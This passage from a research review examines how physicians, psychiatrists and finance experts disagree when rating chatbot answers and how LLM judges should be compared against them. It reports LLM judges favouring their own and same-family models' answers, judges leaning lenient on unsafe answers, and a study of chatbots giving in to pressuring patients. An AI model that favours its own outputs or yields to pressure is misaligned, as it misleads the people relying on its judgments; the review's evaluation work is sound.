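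The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much of the 81.8% is really disagreement. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians differ, which is about 0.22 here. The total variance is 0.181, so the share that comes from physicians differing over the same case is

$$\frac{0.22 / 2}{0.181} \approx 0.61$$

Subtracting the 2.4% for general leniency leaves about 58 percentage points of disagreement that depends on the case. The other 23 or so points in the last row probably come from real differences between answers.

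Physicians still disagreed a lot, and little of their disagreement has a known cause. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it. The disagreement rate did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties, although the researchers had to use a language model to assign specialties to the questions. Among topics close to risk awareness, physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% of cases about hedging. The highest rate, 30.0%, was for whether the chatbot should have asked for more information.

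Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with more disagreement. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately decided as a group whether the question involved any uncertainty, and what kind.

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

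Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 and roughly doubled the rate itself. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is mixed, but fill in missing details differently. The warfarin patient doesn't mention their age or how much ibuprofen they plan to take. One physician might picture a healthy 50-year-old taking a single tablet, while another pictures a frail 85-year-old taking tablets for weeks.

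Even so, the kind of uncertainty in a case explains only about 3.4% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing context, and about two in five disagreements arose in cases where no context was missing. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, so some of the effect may come from criteria that are harder to apply when a question is vague.

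No physician judged the same case twice, so the data don't measure how often physicians would change their own verdicts. Such changes could account for much of the unexplained disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Rating whole answers or single sentences

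*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether the design of the rating task affects agreement, but it also had physicians rate some answers twice. It used 100 real patient questions, each answered separately by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Three physicians rated each answer on correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences.

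The table gives their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa. The two figures for sentences come from different ways of scoring them.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Randolph's kappa assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of options, however often raters choose each one. It therefore gives higher values than Cohen's kappa when most answers get the same verdict. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the high kappa values for correctness are partly due to the choice of measure.

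Rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness, because a physician can often tell whether a sentence is true by reading it closely. Relevance depends on the whole answer, and agreement on it fell by more than half when physicians rated single sentences. Agreement on risks was low in both designs, and how much sentence ratings helped depended on the scoring method.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that risks are hard to rate because physicians have to think about what an answer should have included. LLM judges also had difficulty with omissions in the tests on clinical notes. The definition may have made rating harder too, since it requires an answer that "details all potential consequences". One of the questions was "what causes ringworm?", and physicians could reasonably disagree about whether the answer needs to mention any risks.

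Each of the six physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study. When they rated whole answers, they repeated their verdict on correctness in 97.2% of cases, but their verdict on risks in only 47.2% (17 of 36). When they rated individual sentences, the figure for risks rose to 66.7%. These samples are too small for firm conclusions, but they suggest that labels might differ even when the same physician rates an answer twice, not only when different physicians rate it.

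The design also changed the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. For communicating risks, the averages were 0.03 and 0.29. The physicians' answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues think raters judging whole answers may have mistaken brevity for lower quality. A claim that a chatbot gives more correct answers than doctors could therefore depend on the design the researchers chose.

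Rating answers sentence by sentence took almost twice as long as rating them whole, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. But ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of all six, so evaluators can get most of the benefit for correctness in about the time it takes to rate whole answers. For risks, Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist, which they didn't test.

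### Two experts and a judge

When experts agree fairly well, their agreement sets a standard for an LLM judge to meet. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. Two experts scored a sample of responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol with separate descriptions for each kind of crisis. Three LLM judges scored the same responses, and the researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because its scores were closest to the experts' scores.

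| | The two experts | GPT-4o-mini and an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| Within one point | 95.3% | 84.2% |
| Average difference in points | 0.46 | 0.645 |

The judge matched an expert's score exactly almost as often as the experts matched each other, but large disagreements were more common. Experts differed by more than one point on about 5% of responses, while the judge and an expert differed by that much on about 16%. On this scale, two points can separate a harmful response from a partially appropriate one.

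One expert was also more lenient than the other, giving the higher score on 33.2% of responses and the lower score on only 6.8%. If the study had used only one expert, its estimate of how well chatbots handle a crisis would have depended on which expert it chose.

The order reversed on a different task, in which four experts sorted 206 user messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.553, while GPT-4o-mini's average kappa with them was 0.645. This can happen when each expert has quirks and the judge's labels fall somewhere in the middle. The experts' main difficulty was deciding what counted as an anxiety crisis. When one expert chose that label, another chose "no crisis" about half the time.

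### When unsafe answers are rare

Most chatbot answers are safe, which makes kappa hard to interpret in exactly the evaluations where agreement matters most. Suppose two physicians each review 100 answers. Both call 90 of them safe. They split on the other 10, with each physician alone in calling five unsafe. They agree on 90% of the answers, but each says "safe" 95 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then

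$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

So physicians who agree on nine answers in ten appear to agree slightly less often than they would by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares this example with another in which raters also agree 90% of the time.

| | First pair of raters | Second pair of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 85 |
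| They split | 10 | 10 |
| Both say unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 95% | 94% |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0% | 50% |

The last two rows give agreement for each verdict separately. Agreement on "unsafe" is the share of the two raters' "unsafe" verdicts that were given to answers both called unsafe. For the second pair, that is 10 out of 20.

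Kappa reflects a real problem with the first pair of physicians, who never agreed that any answer was unsafe. It doesn't show that they were guessing, because they may have had good reasons to agree that 90 answers were safe. AC1, which some researchers use because rare outcomes affect it less, doesn't reveal the lack of agreement on unsafe answers at all and is even slightly higher for the first pair. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that readers can't judge AC1 by the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial".

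With so few unsafe answers, changing one rating can also shift kappa noticeably. If the first pair had agreed that one of the answers they split on was unsafe, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.13.

The table of counts is therefore the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. Agreement on "safe" and on "unsafe" should appear separately. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also recommends reporting confidence intervals, the share of answers with each label, and a description of where raters disagree. A percentage alone is simpler to report, but it would make the two pairs in the table look identical. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of simulated counselling sessions, reports only a percentage for safety because unsafe sessions were too rare for Krippendorff's alpha.

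Almost every answer in Diekmann and colleagues' study was harmless, so the low alpha for extent of harm is a reason to doubt that the annotators could identify harmful answers, but not that they could identify harmless ones.

### Why experts disagree

How evaluators should handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause, which an agreement figure doesn't show. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They trace labeling problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeler's identity. For medical and financial answers, the most useful distinction is among carelessness, an unclear task, and a real difference in values or risk tolerance.

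#### Carelessness

A tired physician might skim the warfarin answer and miss that someone has changed the paracetamol limit from five tablets to fifteen. The physician would correct the rating at once if a colleague pointed out the mistake. A physician in Afrasyab's study gave nearly identical reasons for most of the ratings in one sample, which was probably a more serious case.

Evaluators can detect careless ratings by repeating some answers later in the task or by including a few with obvious errors. They can then discard the unreliable ratings or ask for new ones. More raters also help, because people seldom make the same mistake on the same answer.

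#### An unclear task

Suppose a criterion for the warfarin question is "Warns about the interaction with ibuprofen". The answer made mostly of disclaimers states that ibuprofen "could interact with some medicines". One physician might mark the criterion as met, while another might mark it as unmet because the answer doesn't mention warfarin. They could disagree even if both read the answer carefully and would give the patient the same advice.

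Adding more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how people interpret an ambiguous sentence. Evaluators can fix the ambiguity by rewriting the criterion, for example as "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding", and testing the new wording on a few answers. If the question lacks information, they can add the patient's age and other medicines, or tell raters what to assume. The HealthBench results suggest that this would help with some disagreements, but probably not most.

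#### Different values or risk tolerance

Experts can also disagree because they want different things from an answer, even when they understand the task and read carefully. If the patient has already taken one ibuprofen tablet, one physician may think a call to a pharmacist is enough, while another would want every such patient to see a doctor that day. The second physician would catch more bleeds but also send many people to a clinic unnecessarily.

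Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence of this kind of disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight 5-point scales. Despite a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, the intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, which means that less than a third of the variation in scores on each scale came from real differences between responses.

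Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. C explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. Medical rubrics differ over disclaimers in much the same way.

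Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion would not resolve the disagreement, because one of the experts would have to abandon a defensible view of good care. They are probably right about the experts' views, but a more specific rubric could still make the scores agree. If it required a reminder that the chatbot is an AI for any score above 2, Expert A could apply that rule while disagreeing with it. The value judgment would then be in the rubric instead of the ratings, and readers could not notice it unless the rubric's writers explained their choice.

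The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The study attributes this to different risk tolerances and different views on how directive a chatbot should be.

Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. The paper also contradicts itself about the two harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but treats Expert C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 for harm as evidence that C saw the most danger. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least danger, and the study's picture of C as strict about everything would be wrong. Most responses would also have scored near the top for safety,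 which could have lowered the intraclass correlation because, like kappa, it tends to be low when scores vary little.

When experts hold different values, averaging their ratings can be misleading. If one expert gives a response a 2 and another a 4, the average of 3 may describe a standard neither holds. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping their ratings separate, and sending the most disputed responses for closer human review. Testing a judge against such ratings is harder.

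#### Telling the causes apart

Raters can often identify why they disagreed if someone shows them where. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, did this for several questions about each comment. At first, they all gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside different but compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators accepted as reasonable. The proportions may differ for medical advice, but the method would work just as well.

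Close agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Harvey and colleagues point out that human raters, like LLM judges, can share a mistaken assumption or misread an instruction in the same way.

### Finance professionals

Published figures on how far finance professionals agree when they rate advice or risk warnings are very hard to find. Most available studies measure agreement about something else, or agreement between people and an AI judge.

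*Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Five models answered questions about the business sections of annual reports from seven large US technology companies. Five annotators, whom the study describes as experts, rated the answers for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.071 and 0.125 for every combination of model and criterion, so the annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance.

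This doesn't necessarily mean that finance experts can't agree. Average scores were mostly close to 4 out of 5, so the answers may have differed too little for the annotators to tell them apart. The sample size is also unclear. The study describes ratings of 1,050 answers, but nearly all of its published averages are multiples of 1/21, and there were 21 annual reports, so the annotators may have given each model one score per report instead of one per answer. None of the five qualities they rated concerned risk.

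At the other extreme, graders in *FrontierFinance* who used a detailed rubric gave scores that correlated at 0.986. They assessed professional work such as financial models, and their rare disagreements were mostly about whether a model was easy to verify and maintain, not about its numbers. But correlation is a weaker test than agreement, because it doesn't show whether one grader is consistently stricter than another.

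Two other finance studies add little evidence about agreement among experts. The kappas in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* may measure agreement with the judge rather than among the professionals. Krumdick and colleagues' human labels covered only correctness, where experts should find it easiest to agree.

*Fund2Persona* (2026) comes closest to testing advice. Five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience chose the better of two pieces of personalised financial advice, and they agreed with an LLM judge on 78.7% of choices, compared with 50% by chance. That figure combines both groups and doesn't measure how often the professionals agreed with one another.

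Risk may be the hardest part to agree on. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026), three LLM judges scored an automated stock-prediction system on six qualities. They agreed least on whether it took an appropriate amount of risk, with an alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.85 for identifying market conditions. The researchers attribute this to the judges' different assumptions about risk tolerance.

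Human advisers may well disagree too. One might approve of telling the retiree to leave the savings alone until an adviser has checked the fund, while another might think the answer should rule out a leveraged fund for any retiree who depends on the money. Nobody seems to have measured how often advisers would disagree about such an answer, or whether a rubric that specified the retiree's income and plans would help them agree.

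## How should a judge be compared with experts who disagree?

Evaluators should compare a judge with a panel of experts the same way they compare one expert with the rest of the panel, and should count lenient and strict errors separately. The usual method, which counts how often the judge matches the experts' majority verdict, does neither.

### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose five physicians apply the ambiguous criterion "Warns about the interaction with ibuprofen" to two answers. Three physicians mark it as not met by the warfarin answer made mostly of disclaimers, and two mark it as met. All five mark it as not met by the second answer, which recommends ibuprofen without any warning.

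Both answers get the label "not met". If a judge returns "met" for both, the two errors count equally, even though two of the five physicians agreed with the judge on the first answer and none did on the second.

Evaluators could instead count the judge as right whenever it matches at least one expert. This is too generous, because when experts split on a yes/no question, either answer matches at least one of them. In one study covered by the review from Li and colleagues, a judge's agreement was 0.83 when matching any one expert was enough, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

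Sometimes two conflicting verdicts are both right. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might read it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader might recognise a wartime slur. If evaluators accept only one verdict on such items, they will underestimate the judge.

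The researchers suggest reporting a range. Suppose a judge matches the label on 80 of 100 answers, and 12 of its 20 mismatches are on answers where the experts disagreed. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 92%, depending on how many of those 12 verdicts were reasonable.

### Marking every reasonable rating

Rating forms usually make people pick one option, which hides how close the decision was. Guerdan and colleagues compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. A physician who finds an answer barely acceptable would pick "safe" under forced choice, but might mark both "safe" and "unsafe" in a response set.

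In an invented example, ten physicians rate the original warfarin answer, which refers the patient to a pharmacist but doesn't mention bleeding. Two judges each rate the same answer ten times.

| | Only "unsafe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "safe" is reasonable | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten physicians | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 unsafe, 7 safe |
| Judge A, ten runs | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 unsafe, 4 safe |
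| Judge B, ten runs | 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 unsafe, 7 safe |

The physicians' majority label is "safe", so the usual method ranks Judge B higher. But Judge A's response sets are identical to the physicians'. Judge A differs only in how it chooses when both ratings seem reasonable. It always picks "unsafe", while three of the four undecided physicians pick "safe".

Suppose a hospital wants to hold back any answer that at least half of its physicians could reasonably call unsafe. Six of the ten could, so the hospital should hold this answer back. It would do so if it relied on Judge A, but would send the answer to the patient if it relied on Judge B.

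The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend would favour Judge A. For each option, it takes the share of raters who consider that option reasonable, then adds up the squared differences between the judge and the people. The physicians' shares are 0.6 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe". Judge A has the same shares, so its distance from the physicians is 0. Judge B's shares are 0.3 and 0.7, so its distance is

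$$(0.6 - 0.3)^2 + (0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.10$$

The researchers first tested the idea by having five commercial models judge the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one selected using response sets. They later extended the experiment to 11 rating tasks, including relevance and factual consistency. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), reports a maximum loss of 31%. None of the tasks involved medical or financial advice.

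These figures depend on an assumption about the human raters, who had given only forced choices. The researchers modelled the raters' response sets, varying how often someone who picked one option would also have accepted the other. In the warfarin example, three of the seven physicians who picked "safe" would also have accepted the other option, a rate of 0.43. The researchers could measure this rate directly for the judges, and on one task, rating the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Judges clearly differ in how they settle doubtful cases, but how far physicians differ from them is unknown.

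The simplest remedy is to tell raters and judges how to settle such cases, for example by choosing "unsafe" whenever both ratings seem reasonable. A clearly defined "maybe" option would also work. If neither is practical, evaluators can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items did almost as well as complete response sets. When only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full split of votes instead of the majority. That would not help here, because Judge B reproduces the physicians' seven-to-three split exactly.

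### A fair human baseline

Studies often support the claim that a judge "agrees as well as a physician" by comparing the judge's agreement with the panel's combined label against the physicians' agreement with one another. This comparison favours the judge because a combined label is less noisy than one person's verdict.

Suppose each physician is right on 80% of answers and they make their errors independently. Two physicians give the same verdict on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of nine such physicians is right about 98% of the time, so a judge that is also right on 80% of answers matches that majority on

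$$0.80 \times 0.98 + 0.20 \times 0.02 \approx 0.79$$

of them. The judge is no better than a physician, but it appears to be 11 percentage points better. A judge that was right on only 69% of answers would match the majority as often as two physicians match each other.

The remedy is to leave one physician out, combine the verdicts of the rest, and measure how well the one left out agrees with them. Repeating this for every physician gives a fair baseline for the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this matched baseline to three published tests of LLM judges. The tests, all on software, covered summaries of code, messages explaining a change to a program, and the readability of code. The table shows some of the results, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

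| Task | Judge and combined label | Humans with one another | Left-out human and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all 124 items | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Does the message explain why the change was made? All 400 items | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same question, 200 most disputed items | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows, the judge appears to outperform people but scores below the matched baseline, although the readability difference is not statistically significant. On the disputed messages, the judge's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer significant. Across all nine combinations of task and quality, the best judge from the original study scored below the matched baseline. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve the results.

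Even a matched baseline can mislead when evaluators look only at disputed items. Selecting items because the human raters disagreed guarantees that the raters' agreement will look poor. The judge's ratings didn't affect the selection, so its agreement isn't lowered in the same way. He et al. showed this by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. A judge's apparent lead over experts on disputed items may therefore come only from how the items were selected.

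He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives most weight to items on which people agree. The disputed messages in the table make up half of the items but only 17% of that score. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges of code but could be poor for risk awareness. The psychiatrists who rated mental health responses disagreed more about suicidal thoughts than about ADHD, so such a score might give the least weight to some of the most dangerous answers. He and colleagues recommend reporting disputed items separately and keeping people involved in reviewing them.

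Software ratings may differ from medical ones, and some of the raters were students. But a combined label will have a statistical advantage in any field where individual experts' verdicts contain some noise.

Formal tests can also check whether a judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed one for data in which the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to items with different raters. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, swaps one for the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel is no worse than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough, but if only 5% of answers are unsafe, about five of those items will be unsafe, and a judge could pass the test without showing that it can recognise them.

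### Ten physicians and nine judges

The most complete medical comparison of this kind is MedQADE, a German benchmark described in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,800 questions come from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each is a sentence with one gap, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Five models filled in every gap, giving 19,000 answers.

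Ten physicians labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten rated a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth reviewed the question when those two had not settled on a label for every answer. Nine models then judged all 19,000 answers under the same criteria. Both the physicians and the models could see the flashcard's own answer.

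The table shows agreement with the physicians' consensus on the core set, measured by Cohen's kappa, and how often each rater abstained on the easiest and hardest questions in the whole benchmark. The physicians' abstention rates are medians.

| Rater | Kappa | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician, against the other nine | 0.709 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
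| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash came very close to the matched baseline, while GPT-5.4 Mini was about 0.09 below it. The choice of baseline makes a large difference here too. The less careful comparison, which uses the average kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians, would have put Gemini 3 Flash well ahead of physicians and GPT-5.4 Mini level with them.

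In this study, "agrees as well as a physician" means only that Gemini 3 Flash matched the panel's consensus about as well as one physician on the panel matched the others, on short answers to examination questions, with a reference answer in view. The 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so its agreement could still be noticeably worse than a physician's. Philipp and colleagues note that overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equivalence and that their results don't establish clinical safety.

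The test has a good mix of right and wrong answers because the researchers deliberately included many difficult questions. The five models' accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%, so a judge could not do well by accepting every answer. The study supports using a strong judge to mark short factual answers. But an answer of one or two words is too short to include a warning, a hedge or advice on when to seek help, so the study provides no evidence about risk awareness.

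#### Judging their own answers

Five of the judges had also written answers, so the researchers could test for self-preference. They compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with the average verdicts of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than those other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often.

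Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family. Five of six such comparisons showed a positive difference, of 4.0 to 11.5 points. One of the five was Gemini 3 Flash, the judge closest to the physicians, judging Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Differences of this size could change a ranking, since the two best answering models were only 9.4 points apart by the physicians' labels. However, some of the apparent self-preference may be general leniency. A judge that accepted too many answers from every model would also accept its own answers more often than other judges did. A better test would measure leniency against the physicians' labels and check whether the judge was more lenient towards its own answers than towards those from unrelated models.

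#### Deciding when not to judge

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The two best judges did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers. The two weakest abstained fairly often, but one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

Gemini 3 Flash's kappa is more impressive in one respect, because the calculation leaves out abstentions. Physicians could skip answers they felt unable to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash had to judge every answer. But its verdict differed from the consensus on about 12% of the core answers, and nothing in its output marked those verdicts as doubtful, so a hospital that used this judge would not know which ones to send to a physician.

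Abstaining more often would help only if the judge abstained where it was likely to be wrong, which the study didn't test. The instructions allowed abstention only for a lack of medical expertise, and physicians varied widely in how often they abstained. A judge might do better if it had to give the probability that each verdict was right and people checked the least certain verdicts.

### Why equal agreement doesn't mean equal caution

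Agreement measures give a missed unsafe answer and a false alarm the same weight. Suppose a panel has labeled 200 answers, half of them unsafe. A physician outside the panel misses 5 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 25 of the safe ones. A judge does the reverse, missing 25 and wrongly flagging 5. Both agree with the panel on 170 answers and have a kappa of 0.70, but the judge misses five times as many unsafe answers as the physician.

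Real judges can lean in this direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions. It reports how each judge's errors divided when measured against the stricter clinician's verdicts.

| Judge | Passed an answer the clinician called inappropriate | Rejected an answer the clinician called appropriate |
|---|---|---|
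| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 |

Judges are likely to look somewhat lenient when compared with the stricter clinician, since a colleague probably would have too. The sample is also small. Still, all four judges erred toward leniency, so a majority vote among them would probably be lenient too.

A judge can also match clinicians almost perfectly on the main question and still miss a category of poor answer. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed chatbots for care, and the main question was whether the chatbot gave in. Two clinicians rated 95 of the conversations and had a kappa of 0.936 with each other. A panel of three LLM judges had kappas of 0.957 and 0.936 with the two clinicians, so it agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other.

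The clinicians also used a label for chatbots that avoided the issue, one for 5 conversations and the other for 10, but the judges' majority verdict never used it. The judges instead labeled more conversations as appropriate refusals than either clinician did. For a patient, a clear refusal with reasons is very different from an evasive reply, but the main kappa alone doesn't show that the judges missed this difference.

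People may not always be the better raters. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of LLMs matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did, and was less likely to make severe errors. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But this kind of comparison is fair because it measures both the jury and the second panel against the original panels' scores.

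A judge that matches experts on one task may not match them on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five clinical tasks, and none matched physicians' agreement with each other on all five. On one set of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on 82% of scores, while physicians agreed with each other on 77%. On another set, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28% to 30% of scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' average of 74%.

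*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that agrees with them on completeness may not agree with them on safety or on how well an answer conveys uncertainty. A single kappa across all criteria could hide poor agreement on those that concern risk.

Evaluators should publish how many unsafe answers the judge passed and how many safe ones it flagged, alongside the same two counts for each physician left out of the panel. These counts also provide the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct for the judge's errors.

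No finance study seems to have compared a judge with a matched human baseline. He and colleagues think the baseline needs at least four raters to work well, but the finance study with the closest agreement between a judge and a person had only one reviewer. Here too, a judge could have high overall agreement with experts and still lack caution. If three of four advisers would rule out the leveraged fund for the retiree, a judge that always sided with the fourth on such questions could still agree well with the panel on ordinary questions about fees and tax.

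## What counts as an independent human check, and how often is one made?

A human check is independent if the raters are qualified, did not write the rubric or build the system, and rate the answers before discussing them. They also must not know which model or prompt produced an answer or how the judge scored it. Most published studies of LLM judges in healthcare involve people, but often only two or three, and reviews of those studies don't record how independently those people worked. The most careful example in finance has experts label questions rather than answers.

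### The error that each condition prevents

Unqualified raters can share a judge's misconceptions. Someone unfamiliar with leveraged funds might accept a judge's mistaken claim that such a fund doubles the index's return over four months, which would make the judge look accurate. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which the judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time but with subject experts only 64% to 68% of the time. A check that used only lay users would have overestimated the judge's agreement with experts.

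People who wrote a rubric tend to overlook the same things it leaves out. If the warfarin rubric has no criterion for whether the paracetamol limit is safe, its writer could easily miss a dangerous limit when rating answers. Outsiders who only apply the same criteria may miss it too, so it helps if they also give an overall verdict on each answer before they see the rubric.

People who built the system know what they meant it to do, and they usually want it to do well. A developer who told the warfarin chatbot to mention pharmacists because of the bleeding risk may read "check with a pharmacist" as a bleeding warning, though the patient has no way of knowing that bleeding is the reason for the advice.

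Raters who know which model or prompt produced an answer may let their expectations affect their scores. If they know that a new prompt should make answers safer, they may score its answers too generously and make the prompt appear to work better than it does. Hiding the name of the model or prompt doesn't always prevent this. In Afrasyab's study, the blinded physicians may have been able to tell from section labels such as "evidence missing" which prompt had produced an answer.

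Seeing the judge's verdict first is probably the most damaging, because it raises agreement directly. In the earlier example, a physician and a judge disagreed on 20 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.375, and the judge caught half of the 20 answers that the physician considered unsafe. If the physician instead sees each verdict before rating and adopts it in half of the disagreements in each direction, agreement rises from 80% to 90% and kappa rises to 0.69. The judge's measured sensitivity also rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the judge has not changed.

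Discussion among the raters has a similar effect. If three physicians discuss the answers before rating them and two defer to the most senior, all three sets of labels reflect one opinion. Their agreement will look excellent, and any mistake the senior physician makes will appear in all three sets. Raters can still discuss their disagreements afterwards, as long as the researchers keep the original ratings.

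### How often healthcare studies involve experts

The review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues covers 49 studies found in searches that ended in January 2026. The 36 studies that involved people had a median of three human evaluators.

| Human evaluators | Studies |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | 5 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| None, or number not given | 13 |

The review describes the 13 studies in the last row as using no experts, but its own list of studies gives the number of experts as "not specified" or "N/S" for at least seven of them. Some of those may have used experts without reporting how many.

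On the other hand, probably fewer than 36 studies compared a judge with experts answer by answer. That count includes studies in which experts only reviewed a sample of the judge's output. These experts had already seen the judge's verdicts, so their approval is weak evidence. The experts' qualifications across the studies also ranged from decades of specialist experience to graduate study, and six studies didn't state them.

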